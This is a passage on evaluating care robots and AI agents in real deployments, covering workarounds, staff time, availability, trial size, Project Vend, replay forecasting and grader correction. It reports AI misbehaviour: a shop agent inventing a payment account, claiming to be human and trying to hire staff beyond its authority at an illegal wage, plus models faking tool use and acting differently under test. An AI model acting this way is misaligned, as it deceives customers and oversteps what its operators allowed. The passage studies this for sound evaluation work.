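The table may understate how much staffing matters compared with faults, because about half the studies took place in private homes, which have no care staff. Koh and colleagues also found that researchers had paid far more attention to the robots than to the organisations using them. The table therefore shows what researchers reported, which may differ from what stopped people using the robots. In one study, the robot caused tension between staff who used it and colleagues who thought other work should come first, which a questionnaire about the robot's ease of use would not have picked up.

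### Four kinds of workaround

A workaround is an unofficial change people make to how they work, either to make a system usable or to avoid it. Staff can repair the system, limit it to easy cases, use it for another purpose or quietly leave it unused. The Canadian interviews include an example of each.

Staff could in principle drive Double from one resident's room to the next, but it was slow to reconnect to the Wi-Fi, so busy staff carried it instead. It weighed 7.3 kg, which two women said was too heavy. The robot's log would show only an ordinary call in each room. An evaluator could discover the carrying by shadowing, which means following an employee through a shift and noting what she does and for how long. One shift is not enough, because people change how they work when somebody is watching, and work on a quiet Tuesday is a poor guide to work on a Sunday when two people are off sick.

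Limiting a system to easy cases is harder to notice, because the remaining uses all appear to work. After a relative drove the robot into the path of a care worker, a supervisor decided to keep the robot in one place for safety. Calls continued, but relatives could no longer drive around to see where the resident lived. An evaluator would see this change in logs of how far the robot travelled. The evaluator should also compare the list of users with the list of residents. If 12 of 40 eligible residents account for all the calls, the other 28 may be hard of hearing, share a small room or have no relatives who call. Each explanation leads to a different conclusion about the robot.

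A coordinator at a private care home also used Double to show live entertainment to residents who could not come downstairs. She placed a laptop beside the entertainers on the ground floor and the robot beside the residents upstairs, but stopped because they could barely hear the show at full volume. In a log, this would look like a long family call. Time diaries, in which staff write down what they did during each part of a shift, can identify such uses, but the form needs a blank line for them because staff who see only a list of approved activities will tick the closest one.

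A robot can go unused without its technical record showing a problem, because a covered robot can still be charged, connected and ready for use. At one home, residents' relatives sometimes called and found the robot covered. A supervisor said this mostly happened at the beginning, before staff were comfortable with the robot. Staff at another home had worried that families would watch them through the robot and complain, and a similar worry may explain the covering at the first home.

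Comparing the log with the staff roster can help show whether the robot's use depends on who is working. Suppose a robot handles 55 calls on the 22 weekdays of a month and four on the eight weekend days. That is 2.5 calls a day during the week and 0.5 at weekends, even though relatives probably have more time then. The evaluator should check whether the people who keep the robot charged have weekends off, or whether weekend staff cover the robot. Asking a whole shift about this is better than naming individuals, because staff who expect blame will hide the next workaround more carefully.

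### Fault reports and useful adaptations

People carried the robot only because its Wi-Fi was slow to reconnect, so the carrying was evidence of a fault. The concert was a good idea, but it showed that the robot's loudspeaker was too weak. It would have been worth repeating with a louder robot.

Other workarounds protect people. Keeping the robot in one place makes a narrow room safer but removes Double's main advantage over a tablet. A home that never lets the robot move should find out whether a tablet on a stand would work as well. Covering the camera may stop a relative from seeing a roommate during personal care. Instead of banning covers and losing that protection, managers could give staff an approved way to switch off the camera and a rule about when to switch it back on.

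Staff can usually say whether they would keep a workaround after the developer fixed the fault that caused it. The evaluator also needs to know who does the extra work and whether the resident still gets the intended benefit. Sometimes a workaround helps the resident more than the intended use would. A woman in the Dutch dementia home used to complain a lot during morning care, so staff made a SARA programme of songs chosen for her. She sang along while they finished the whole routine. A trial that measured only quiz sessions and exercise classes would have missed perhaps the most useful thing the robot did there.

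During a trial, it is usually better to allow any safe workaround and record when it started, because scores from before and after that date may reflect different ways of working. Forbidding workarounds might keep the homes comparable, but the results would describe a way of working that ends with the trial.

### From minutes to money

In an invented example, a robot leads a 30-minute exercise group five times a week, which a care worker used to lead.

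| Task | Change in staff minutes per week |
|---|---|
| Leading the group | −150 |
| Fetching, starting and returning the robot | +50 |
| Staying in the room for half of each session | +75 |
| Charging, cleaning and updates | +20 |
| Dealing with faults | +15 |
| Training new staff, averaged over the year | +5 |
| Total | +15 |

The first row alone shows a saving of two and a half hours, but when the other rows are included, the robot adds a quarter of an hour of staff time. It would save an hour if staff could safely leave the room throughout, so the result depends mainly on a decision about supervision. Training can also take a lot of staff time at the start. A half-hour session for all 37 care workers at Sakura would have taken 18.5 hours of working time.

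Saving staff time does not necessarily save money. If 12 employees each gain five minutes, the home still needs all 12, and its wage bill stays the same. Residents may benefit if staff use the time to talk to them. Evaluators should therefore report the minutes saved first, then whether the home could change its rota as a result.

Mervin and colleagues (2018) analysed the costs of the Australian PARO trial in *The Cost-Effectiveness of Using PARO, a Therapeutic Robotic Seal, to Reduce Agitation*. Compared with usual care, PARO cost $50.47 more per resident and the plush toy $37.26 more. Each point of improvement in staff-rated agitation cost $13.01 with PARO and $12.85 with the toy, so the toy was very slightly better value. Both were cheap compared with estimates for group activities and sensory treatments.

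Those ratios are less precise than they look. A cost of $13.01 per point implies that PARO improved agitation by about 3.9 points, which matches the difference in the raw scores. But in the trial's main analysis, the estimated improvement was 1.89 points for PARO and 0.90 for the toy. With those figures, a point costs about $27 with PARO and $41 with the toy, and PARO becomes the better value. Neither improvement was statistically significant, so a home might pay for either one and get no reduction in agitation.

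The toy group cost nearly three-quarters as much as the PARO group, which suggests that much of the expense came from bringing something to each resident rather than from the electronics. A home should redo the calculation with its own wages and frequency of use. If a robot costs $6,000 and lasts five years, it costs $1,200 a year. Before staff time, that is $1.15 per session at 20 sessions a week, or $50 per session at two sessions a month.

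### More robots and more staff

Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston (2024) surveyed Japanese nursing homes repeatedly for *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes*. They found that robot adoption was associated with higher employment and better staff retention, especially for care workers on flexible contracts. If robots were replacing care workers, we would expect employment to be lower. Homes with robots also restrained residents less often and had fewer pressure ulcers, but homes that used robots to help residents move about had more falls. These are correlations, and a well-run home might buy robots, keep its staff and prevent pressure ulcers without any of these causing the others.

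A team with some of the same researchers makes a stronger causal claim with older data. In *Robots and labor in the service sector*, Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues (2026) analysed 857 nursing homes in 2017, 26% of which had a robot. After adjusting for differences between homes, they found about 4% more care workers in homes with robots, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They then estimated the effect of adopting a robot using differences in how many robots per home Japanese prefectures planned to subsidise. If those prefectures did not differ in other ways that affect staffing, the subsidy works like the random offer in an encouragement design. On that assumption, adopting a robot increased the number of care workers by 28% and nurses by 39%.

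The size of that effect is hard to believe. An average home had 42 care workers, so 28% is about 12 more people. The typical subsidy was at most 100,000 yen per robot, or about $1,000, and the most common robots were monitors that tell staff when a resident has left the bed or fallen. Eggleston and colleagues suggest that homes with hiring problems are more likely to buy robots, which would hide a positive effect in the direct comparison. They checked many characteristics of the prefectures and found no significant link with the subsidies. Even so, a prefecture that subsidized robots generously may have helped its homes in other ways not captured in the data.

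All of the increase was in non-regular staff, who often work part-time, and the survey did not record hours. Eggleston and colleagues accept that total staff time may not have changed. For example, a home that replaces six full-time employees with 12 half-time ones has six more employees but no more hours of care. We also cannot tell from the number of employees whether robots reduce or increase workload. Robots may make the job easier, so that more people take it and stay, or they may create enough extra work to require more people.

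These findings do not contradict Wright's. Only 2.8% of the homes had communication robots, the category closest to PARO and Pepper, while 14.9% had monitors. Monitors can save staff trips to bedrooms at night, and staff don't have to fetch them or join in exercises with them. In a Japanese government survey that Eggleston and colleagues cite, 32% of workers who had used a monitor said it reduced the number of visits to residents' rooms.

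### AI scribes and the work of checking

Hospitals buy AI scribes, much as care homes buy lifting devices, to relieve staff of a tiring task. In the Los Angeles trial, the scribe Nabla cut doctors' total writing time by 9.5%, although they used it in only about a third of visits. If doctors' other notes took as long as before, the notes they wrote with Nabla took about 29% less time (9.5% ÷ 0.33).

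The doctors chose when to use Nabla and may have limited it to easy cases, as the Canadian staff did with the telepresence robot, so a hospital might not save 29% by making doctors use it for every visit. A conversation with one patient about a single problem is probably easier to summarise than one in which a daughter interprets and the patient keeps changing the subject. An evaluator could compare the length, language and complexity of visits with and without the scribe, then ask doctors why they switched it off.

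Doctors also have to check what the scribe writes. Those in the Los Angeles trial reported that drafts occasionally contained clinically significant inaccuracies. A timer that runs while a note is open includes the time a doctor spends correcting it, so the measured time saving already accounts for that work. But careless checking also increases the measured saving. A 600-word draft takes two and a half minutes to read at 240 words a minute. If a doctor signs it after 20 seconds, the log shows a large saving, and any error the doctor missed stays in the patient's record. Evaluators should therefore look for notes that doctors signed faster than anyone could read them, and compare a random sample of signed notes with recordings of the visits.

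Some of the checking may fall to people whose time isn't measured. A pharmacist may have to phone about a dose, or a nurse may have to search a long note for one instruction. If a scribe makes each note 100 words longer and five colleagues later read it, they spend about two extra minutes in total. The 2026 crossover trial found a difference of 3.19 minutes a day between two scribes, so if the faster one wrote notes that much longer, two visits a day could cancel its advantage. An evaluator could test for this by asking nurses, pharmacists and billing staff to keep time diaries for a week before the scribe is introduced and again a few months later.

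## Recording faults, recovery and harm

Time diaries show how much work a system creates on an ordinary day, but evaluators also need to know what happens when it breaks down. Developers often describe reliability with a success rate, the share of attempted tasks that a system completes. This is a poor measure for a robot that runs all day, because it leaves out the tasks the robot never attempts while it is broken down. If a robot completes 49 tasks on Monday morning, then gets stuck in a corridor on the fiftieth and stays there until Friday, its success rate for the week is 98%.

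A robot that does 100 tasks a day and completes 99% of them still fails about once a day. If each task is equally likely to fail, the robot has a 37% chance of getting through a day without a failure, and less than a 0.1% chance of getting through a week. How much a failure matters depends on how the robot recovers. A robot that backs away from a chair and tries again loses ten seconds, while one that needs an engineer may be out of use for two days.

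### Failure, repair and availability

The mean time between failures is the total time a system runs divided by the number of failures. The mean time to repair is the average time from a failure until the system works again. Together they give availability, the share of time for which the system works:

availability = mean time between failures ÷ (mean time between failures + mean time to repair)

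If a robot fails after every 20 hours of running and takes two hours to repair, its availability is 20 ÷ 22, or 91%. Cutting the repair to 30 minutes raises it to 20 ÷ 20.5, or 98%. With two-hour repairs, the robot would have to run for 80 hours between failures, four times as long, to reach the same availability. Shortening repairs, for example by adding a restart button that a care assistant can find, may be much cheaper.

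Repair time should include the wait for someone to notice the fault and for help to arrive. If a robot stops at 6 p.m. on Friday and a technician takes five minutes to restart it at 10 a.m. on Monday, the trial should record a repair time of about 64 hours.

Two robots can have the same availability but differ in ways that matter to staff. A robot that stops for six minutes after every hour of running has an availability of 91%, the same as one that stops for two hours after every 20 hours of running. The first robot fails more than 20 times a day, however, and staff may have to restart it each time. An evaluator should also report the number of failures and the time of day they occur, because a robot that breaks down only during the morning exercise class can't be relied on for that class, even if its availability is high.

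### Robots that ran for weeks

*The STRANDS Project* (Hawes, Burbridge and colleagues, 2016) describes four deployments of wheeled robots that navigated on their own and returned to a charger. Two were in a Vienna care hospital, where the robot guided visitors, displayed the date and the menu, and assisted in walking therapy. In the other two, a robot patrolled offices for a security company.

The researchers measured how long a robot ran before it failed and could not recover, or needed an unplanned visit from an expert. A robot could do well on that measure by sitting on its charger, so they also measured how much of its permitted working time, usually office hours, it spent on tasks. The average run length in the table is the total running time divided by the number of runs.

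| | Hospital 2014 | Offices 2014 | Hospital 2015 | Offices 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total running time, including nights | 20 days 19 hours | 21 days | 27 days 8 hours | 35 days 3 hours |
| Number of runs | 18 | 18 | 5 | 2 |
| Average run | 1.2 days | 1.2 days | 5.5 days | 17.6 days |
| Longest run | 7 days 3 hours | 6 days 19 hours | 15 days 6 hours | 28 days |
| Working time spent on tasks | 39% | 18% | 54% | 51% |

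In 2014 most failures were software crashes or freezes, which the team then fixed. Of the seven runs in 2015, two ended because of bugs in the project's own software and four because of problems with other software or hardware. The remaining run ended when a decorator switched the robot off. The 28-day run stopped when the motors no longer responded to commands.

The hospital's average of 5.5 days between failures is a rough estimate. If failures occur at random, five in 27 days are consistent with a true average of anywhere from about two to 17 days. A care home would need a longer trial to learn whether to expect a breakdown twice a week or twice a month.

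Those seven runs also included many failures that the robots recovered from. The 2015 logs contain 900 successful recoveries from navigation trouble, about one per 75 metres travelled, and 1,388 unsuccessful attempts. Hawes and colleagues counted a recovery as successful if no other failure followed within a minute or a metre. When a robot got stuck on carpet, it drove its motors harder, which worked in only 16 of 263 attempts. When something pressed its bumper, a safety cut-off stopped the wheels and the robot asked people nearby to push it clear, which worked 177 times.

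An evaluator could report either seven failures or about 900 for the same two deployments. The lower figure helps a manager estimate how often the home will need an expert. The higher figure is a better guide to how often the robot will block a corridor or interrupt someone, because it includes incidents where a passing nurse pushed the robot and the run continued.

Staff did not always know how to give that push. After the first Vienna deployment, researchers interviewed ten employees, six of whom had come across the robot calling for help. Two helped it themselves and four fetched someone else. Those who did not help said they were unsure what to do or were afraid of damaging it. In a questionnaire, 25 of the 45 employees who answered the question did not find the robot's behaviour predictable. The researchers also watched the robot greet passers-by in the lobby for 24 half-hour sessions.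 They lost another six sessions, a fifth of the total, to technical problems with the robot.

### Hobbit at home

In a private home, there may be nobody to free a stuck robot or restart it. *Enabling Long-term Human-Robot Interaction* (Bajones, 2023) describes trials in which 18 older people in Austria, Greece and Sweden each had a Hobbit robot at home for three weeks. Hobbit had wheels, a touch screen and an arm to pick things up off the floor. It also gave reminders and was supposed to detect falls. Bajones reports that users received the robots well and found them easy to handle and effective in meeting their needs.

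*Implications of Doing Research on Socially Assistive Robots in Real Homes* (Frennert, Eftring and Östlund, 2017) gives a less favourable account of the Swedish part of these trials. The seven Swedish participants were women aged 76 to 90 who lived alone. The researchers visited them repeatedly and asked them to keep diaries, in addition to the questionnaires and interviews used in all three countries. The women spoke well of robots, but mostly used Hobbit to entertain visitors. When alone, they tried it once a day or every few days because they thought the researchers expected it.

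Hobbit lost track of its position in narrow corridors and when somebody moved the furniture. It then ran into furniture and walls until a developer came to reset its position. Ramps over high thresholds shook its head so much that the camera sometimes needed recalibrating. All the women wanted to be able to switch the robot off, but it had no off switch because a developer had to restart it and recalibrate the cameras and arm after a shutdown. An evaluator should count developers' visits and record how long each person waited for one.

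Hobbit was meant to patrol the home every three hours and ask whether the user was all right, but most of the women said that the patrols and reminders worked only occasionally. The logs showed that they had often pressed "rest" to send the robot to its charger. The designers had intended that button for bedtime and outings, and it also stopped the patrols and reminders. Because the software was working as designed, a count of software errors would have missed the problem, but a check of whether each planned patrol took place would have found it the first day a patrol was missed.

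The women also could not tell faults from their own mistakes. One put her glasses case on the floor, stood two metres away and pointed at it. After about 45 seconds, Hobbit announced that it had found the case, moved closer and then said it could not detect an object. She waited another minute, sent the robot back to its charger and picked up the case with her own gripper. Software problems that nobody had explained to the participants caused the faults in the robot's other object functions.

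Frennert and colleagues argue that a team should fix such faults during the trial, because otherwise participants will report the same problems for weeks and may stop using the robot. However, the robot in the third week then differs from the one in the first. If failures drop from six a week to two after a repair, the average of four describes neither version. In a pilot, it is still better to make the repair, record the date and report the two periods separately. Before a randomised trial, the team should find and fix most of these faults and decide which later repairs it will allow.

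### What to record, and who should do it

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues propose a wider set of measures, many of which a robot cannot record on its own. The table lists the main measures, with suggestions for who could record each.

| Measure | Who could record it |
|---|---|
| Near misses, such as a robot stopping just short of a resident | Staff, on a short form; the evaluator checks the robot's sensor records |
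| False alarms per resident per day | The log counts alarms; the employee who responds marks each as true or false |
| Time to recover from a fault | The log, or staff if the robot cannot detect the fault |
| Time between failures, remote resets and requests for support | The home's maintenance team and the supplier |
| Missed dockings and lost network connections | The log |
| Change in staff workload | An observer, or staff in time diaries |
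| Use of mute, pause and opt-out | The log; staff note spoken refusals |
| Minutes of use and share of residents taking part | The log; staff note who took part |

The unit used to report false alarms matters. A rate of 0.2 per resident per day sounds low, but in a home with 60 residents it means 12 a day, or 84 a week. If the system also detects two real falls a week, only about one alarm in 43 is real, and staff may start to respond more slowly. The evaluator should also report how many hours the detector was switched on, because it can't raise false alarms while it is unplugged.

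The number of near misses recorded depends on people's willingness to report them. A rise in the second month may mean that the robot has become more dangerous or that staff have learned how to report near misses. Comparing the reports with the robot's record of emergency stops can help show which explanation is right.

### Harm from a working system

A robot can harm people without any technical fault. In the PARO trial, some residents became angry when the seal interrupted them or an assistant took it away. Hobbit's patrols could wake someone from a nap every time they ran correctly. To measure this harm, an observer can note what residents were doing when the robot approached and whether they resumed the activity afterwards.

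Residents may become distressed at losing a robot only after the last planned measurement, so staff should watch for distress for several weeks, particularly in residents who kept the robot close or asked for it by name. They should also record whether a resident with dementia keeps searching for it. Someone who cannot remember why the robot is gone may need the explanation every day. A home can reduce the risk by deciding before the trial whether residents may keep the robot, and by withdrawing it gradually if they may not.

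False reassurance occurs when people rely on a safety function that is not protecting them. If one of the Swedish women had fallen after pressing "rest", her family might have assumed that Hobbit would find her on its next patrol. A daughter might call less often because she trusts the robot to check on her mother. The evaluator should ask families what they believe the system does, then compare their answers with what it actually does.

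Missed falls do not appear in an alarm log. Suppose the log contains seven correct fall alarms, but the home's incident book records ten falls. The system then missed at least three. It may have missed more, since a resident can get up after a fall without telling anyone.

People can also lose privacy when everything works as intended. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues distinguish control over personal data, respect for the norms of places such as bedrooms and bathrooms, and the right to refuse, pause or mute a device. They suggest counting how often people pause or opt out, but a low count could mean either that residents are comfortable with the device or that they don't know how to stop it. With Hobbit, a count of switch-offs would have been zero even though all seven Swedish participants wanted an off switch. Evaluators can ask residents to show how they would pause the system, and should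 also ask roommates and visitors, who may appear in its recordings without having agreed to take part.

### Why small trials miss rare harms

A trial in which nobody suffers serious harm is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. If each person's risk of serious harm is p, the probability that all n people escape it is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 18 people, the number in the Hobbit trials, this probability stays above 5% until the risk reaches about 15%. So even if all 18 escaped serious harm, the evaluator could not rule out serious harm to one user in seven. For larger trials, this upper limit is roughly 3 ÷ n.

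The same reasoning applies to time. Eighteen people who each have a robot for three weeks give 378 days of use. If no serious accident happens in that time, the data are still consistent with one accident per robot every 126 days. At that rate, a care group with 20 such robots would have an accident about every six days.

Suppose a robot seriously injures one resident in 200 over three months. A three-month trial with 60 residents has a 26% chance of including at least one such injury. To have a 95% chance, it would need about 600 residents. These figures assume that residents' risks are independent, but a badly placed charger could endanger everyone in the same corridor.

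Researchers may be able to link an unusual injury, such as a hand trapped in a robot's arm, to the robot from a single case. This is much harder for harms that also happen without the robot. If 30% of residents fall in three months under usual care and the robot raises this to 33%, a trial would need roughly 3,800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if it randomised whole homes. Researchers running a small trial should therefore investigate each serious event and near miss individually, and the home should keep recording them after the trial. The researchers can report the number of harms and the upper limit, but should not call the robot safe just because they recorded no harms.

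### An AI agent runs a shop

Project Vend is one of the more detailed public accounts of an AI agent's faults over several months of real use. In 2025 Anthropic, which develops Claude, opened a small shop in its San Francisco office with Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company. A Claude agent chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers through the chat system Slack, while people restocked the shelves. Andon Labs had already tested models on a simulated vending-machine business, and the shop was meant to show how well those results carried over to a real one.

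Anthropic's *Project Vend* covers the first phase, which lasted about a month. The agent told customers to pay into an account it had made up, sold metal cubes for less than they cost and gave discounts to almost anyone who asked. One night it also claimed to be a person, and the next morning it promised to wear a blue blazer while delivering goods.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that newer models replaced the first one in the second phase. The agent could now see what each item had cost, browse suppliers' websites, keep customer records and collect payment before ordering. New instructions made it check prices and delivery times before giving a quote. Two more agents joined it, one to make custom merchandise and one to act as its manager. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared.

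Anthropic considers the required checks among the most effective changes, and the manager among the least effective. Discounts fell by about 80% after the manager arrived, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The manager refused more than 100 requests for leniency towards customers but approved about eight times as many. An evaluator who counted only discounts would have thought this fault was nearly fixed, when much of the generosity had shifted to refunds and store credits.

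The second phase also produced new faults:

- The agents were ready to fix a price for a large quantity of onions to be bought in January, a type of contract that US law has banned since 1958.
- After a report of shoplifting, the shopkeeping agent tried to hire an employee as a security officer for $10 an hour. It had no authority to hire anyone, and the wage was below California's legal minimum.
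- During a vote on a name for the manager, it believed one person's unsupported claim about how a whole department had voted, then announced that an employee had become the chief executive.
- The shopkeeper and its manager sometimes exchanged messages all night about "eternal transcendence".

Anthropic says that simulations "only get you so far" and that the shop exposed it to unexpected situations, but it does not check each fault against the simulation's records. A simulation's results could easily omit these faults, because they depended on colleagues playing tricks, on local law or on what the agents did when nobody was buying. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the current version of the simulation, scores models on their bank balance after a simulated year, with GPT-6 Astra averaging $15,515 and Claude Opus 5 averaging $11,182. An illegal contract can be profitable, so even a simulation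 that included one might give the model a good score for it.

Measuring availability would not have revealed these faults either. A robot with a dead motor stops, but the shopkeeping agent kept taking orders while giving out a false payment account. For this kind of fault, the evaluator should record who noticed it, how long that took and what the agent did in the meantime. Colleagues who happened to be reading the chat stopped the onion contract and the illegal wage offer. The evaluator should record both as near misses, because another workplace might not have had anyone who knew the law on onion contracts.

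Too much changed between the phases to tell how much of the improvement came from the newer models. Anthropic's staff had also begun to tire of pressing the agent for deals, so discounts might have fallen even if the agent had stayed as easy to persuade. This novelty effect among testers makes the system look safer over time. When Anthropic handed the agent to The Wall Street Journal, reporters there talked it into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and all its stock, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026).

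Dividing the number of faults by the number of attempts to cause them would help separate the two explanations. Suppose customers ask for an unjustified discount 200 times in the first month and get it 100 times, then ask 40 times in the sixth month and get it 20 times. The number of unjustified discounts has fallen by 80%, but the agent still grants half of the requests.

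## Adapting the method to AI agents

Anthropic replaced the model running its shop partway through Project Vend, so the second phase tested a different agent from the first. Researchers who study care robots rarely face this problem. In the Australian trial, for example, a resident held the same PARO in week 10 as in week 1.

### Where the comparison with robots fails

Much of the method applies to AI agents unchanged. An evaluator still has to measure how long people spend checking the agent, find out who has stopped using it, and ask what simpler software would have achieved.

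AI agents differ from care-home robots most obviously in how fast they change. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues studied four successive versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 reasoning models, all in use between August 2025 and March 2026. Anyone who began a year-long trial with the first version would have had to deal with at least three replacements.

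Copies of an agent also share their faults. Suppose 500 shops each use an agent to handle refunds, and each agent has a 1% chance of a serious fault after an update. If the faults were independent, like worn motors, they would affect five shops on average and almost never more than ten. If the fault is in software that all the shops run, there is a 99% chance that no shop has it and a 1% chance that all 500 do. The average is still five, but a company can handle five affected shops much more easily than 500. But someone has to find a shared fault only once to fix it everywhere.

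Agents usually leave fuller records than robots. A log can contain every message and action, while the Cornwall care homes filled in their robot pet diaries on fewer than a quarter of the days. But even a complete log omits what people did afterwards, such as whether they acted on a chatbot's advice.

A care home has a fixed number of beds, but an agent can gain users quickly, and later users may differ from the first ones. A model may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested, whereas a robot seal responds to stroking the same way in a laboratory and a lounge.

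### Trials of a model that has already been replaced

By the time the results of a year-long trial come out, the AI company has probably replaced the model. This is a serious objection to long trials, and it applies to the slowdown that METR measured in early 2025. But METR also found in the same trial that software developers misjudged their own time savings, and this may well still hold after several new models because it concerns people's judgement.

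An evaluator can keep the effect estimate current by running a rolling trial. Each month, a new group of people joins, and the evaluator randomly assigns half to get the agent immediately and half to wait three months. If 50 people join each month, the 95% interval for that month's standardised effect is about ±0.55, so only a very large change from one month to the next would stand out. After a year, with 600 people, the interval for the average effect narrows to ±0.16. The evaluator can report the average and plot the monthly estimates to see whether the benefit is growing.

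Logging the model version for each task lets the evaluator compare results before and after an update. The developer can also keep a randomly chosen 5% of users on the old version for a few weeks, if that is safe, to separate the effect of the update from that of the season. Otherwise, an update released just before the summer holidays may appear to have reduced everyone's workload.

An evaluator should record an agent's instructions, tools and permissions as well as its version number. Williams and colleagues tracked how often the GPT-5 models misbehaved and found that, for a typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more within one model's period of use than between that model and the next. For the kinds that varied most, the rate varied more between models. OpenAI had also changed the models' standing instructions during those periods, which could explain some of the variation. The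 software around the model matters too. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face said that better surrounding software could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one.

The outcome should also be one that applies to any version of the model. Working hours per completed task, minutes of checking and the share of results that people keep will mean the same next year, but the number of times staff correct a particular formatting error may not, because the next model may never make that error. Another option is to evaluate the organisation instead of the model. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses AI companies, including their safeguards, and METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, not at each release.

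If a new version in a rolling trial can do a whole job and the old one could only help with parts of it, an average over both describes neither version. The evaluator should then start a new average. Evaluators should decide before the trial what kind of change would justify this, because otherwise they may be tempted to start again whenever the results are disappointing.

### Replaying real requests

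Before releasing a new version, a developer can test it on requests that people sent to the old one. Williams and colleagues took a random sample of real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. Software then searched the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour and estimated how often each known kind occurred. After the release, the team applied the same measurements to real conversations to check its forecasts.

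The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about using a tool, in about 1.3 million conversations. They compared replay with a more common test that uses prompts that had caused trouble before. That test covers only prohibited content. The rate of such content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Replay correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of them, and the more common test did so in seven.

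Replay was less good at predicting exact rates. For GPT-5.4, the researchers compared it with assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Replay came closer for only 11 of the 20 kinds and was no more accurate overall. Where the rate really changed, it came closer in eight of 11 cases. A developer doesn't know beforehand which rates will change, which is a reason to run the replay and also keep the old figures for comparison.

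The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The team predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the error came from differences between the replay software and the real product. Without those differences, the largest error for any kind of misbehaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team fixed its GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the real results, but it had changed the replay method after the model's release, so the forecasts were not quite made in advance.

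Replaying an agent's work is harder because the agent acts on things outside the conversation. If a developer replays a request to delete old files, the new version must not delete real ones. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools' responses, using a copy of the original code and records of earlier responses. They showed a judging model one real and one simulated continuation and asked which was real. It chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the imitating model didn't have the code and records, the judging model chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time.

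Outside evaluators rarely have a developer's private logs, but they can replay public conversations. The researchers tried this with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, which volunteers contributed in 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. That is accurate enough to distinguish a common problem from a rare one, at least for chatbots. WildChat conversations are a much weaker guide to agents that edit files.

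Replay doesn't show how users would react to the new version, because they wrote their messages to the old one. A care home could record every request residents made to Pepper and test a better robot on them, but it wouldn't learn what residents would ask once the robot understood them. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found little benefit in simulating several further messages, so the missing reactions may not matter much for forecasting a model's misbehaviour over a few months. They matter more for measuring usefulness, since people who trust an agent more may give it different work.

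### Releasing a version in stages

A staged release shows how real users react while limiting how many of them a shared fault can harm. The developer might give the new version to its own employees first, then to 1% of users, then 10%, then everyone. Before starting, it should decide which results would stop the release, who can stop it and how quickly they can restore the old version.

Evaluators should choose the early users at random. Volunteers for a trial version are likely to be more skilled and more forgiving than other users, much as the residents who finished the CARESSES trial were healthier than most.

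Suppose the 1% stage covers 10,000 conversations a day. A fault that occurs once in 2,000 conversations will appear about five times on the first day, while one that occurs once in a million has about a 7% chance of appearing within a week. Some faults also take time to show. If reviewers usually discover mistakes in an agent's code after a month, a two-day stage is too short to count them, however many people take part. The developer can widen the release while continuing to track the first users.

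### Sampling the logs

Nobody can read a million conversations, so evaluators read a sample. A random sample gives a fair picture of ordinary use but contains few dangerous cases. In an example from Williams and colleagues, a failure that happens once in ten million conversations would probably not appear even in a sample of a million. They suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for the oversampling.

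In a hypothetical example, an agent handles a million conversations a month. In 10,000 of them, it sends money, deletes files or writes to someone outside the company. Reviewers read 1,000 of these risky conversations and 1,000 of the others.

| | Conversations | Read | Serious errors found | Estimated errors in the month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky actions | 10,000 | 1,000 | 50 | 500 |
| All others | 990,000 | 1,000 | 2 | 1,980 |

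The reviewers found errors in 52 of 2,000 conversations, or 2.6%. This greatly overstates the agent's error rate in real use, because conversations with risky actions make up half the sample but only 1% of use. Weighting each group by its real share gives about 2,480 errors in a million conversations, or 0.25%. Most of these errors seem to be in ordinary conversations, but the estimate for that group is based on two cases, and its 95% interval runs from about 240 to 7,100 errors. The reviewers should read more ordinary conversations before deciding where to look for faults.

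A random sample is still necessary, however good the list of risky actions is, because the list contains only risks that somebody thought of. Few people would have included onion contracts, for example.

### Correcting an automatic grader

Even a sample may be too large for people to read, so developers often have a model grade the conversations. The grader will miss some errors and flag some good work. Its sensitivity is the share of real errors that it flags, and its specificity is the share of error-free conversations that it leaves unflagged. The evaluator can estimate the true error rate with this formula:

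true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the grader flags 6% of conversations, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.97. The true error rate is (0.06 − 0.03) ÷ (0.80 − 0.03), or about 3.9%. In 10,000 conversations, about 390 contain errors, and the grader flags 312 of them. It also flags 3% of the 9,610 without errors, or about 288, so nearly half of the 600 flagged conversations contain no error.

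To measure sensitivity and specificity, people have to grade a large random sample of both flagged and unflagged conversations without seeing the grader's verdicts. If the specificity of 0.97 comes from 200 good conversations, of which the grader wrongly flagged six, the true specificity could easily be from 0.94 to 0.99, and the corrected error rate from zero to about 6%. With 2,000 good conversations, the range for the error rate narrows to roughly 3% to 5%.

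The formula doesn't help much when misbehaviour is rare. Calculator hacking occurred about 35 times per 100,000 replies, and a grader with a specificity of 0.97 would wrongly flag about 3,000 replies out of the same number. People should check the flagged replies and count the confirmed cases. They should also check a sample of the unflagged replies to see what the grader misses.

A new version may also write in a style that misleads the grader more often, so evaluators should measure the grader's accuracy again after each major update. For their replay results, Williams and colleagues used the same automatic graders before and after release, so a forecast could match the later figure even if both were wrong by the same amount. The graders had passed earlier checks, but the researchers acknowledge that these graders may be imperfect.

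### Studying use without reading conversations

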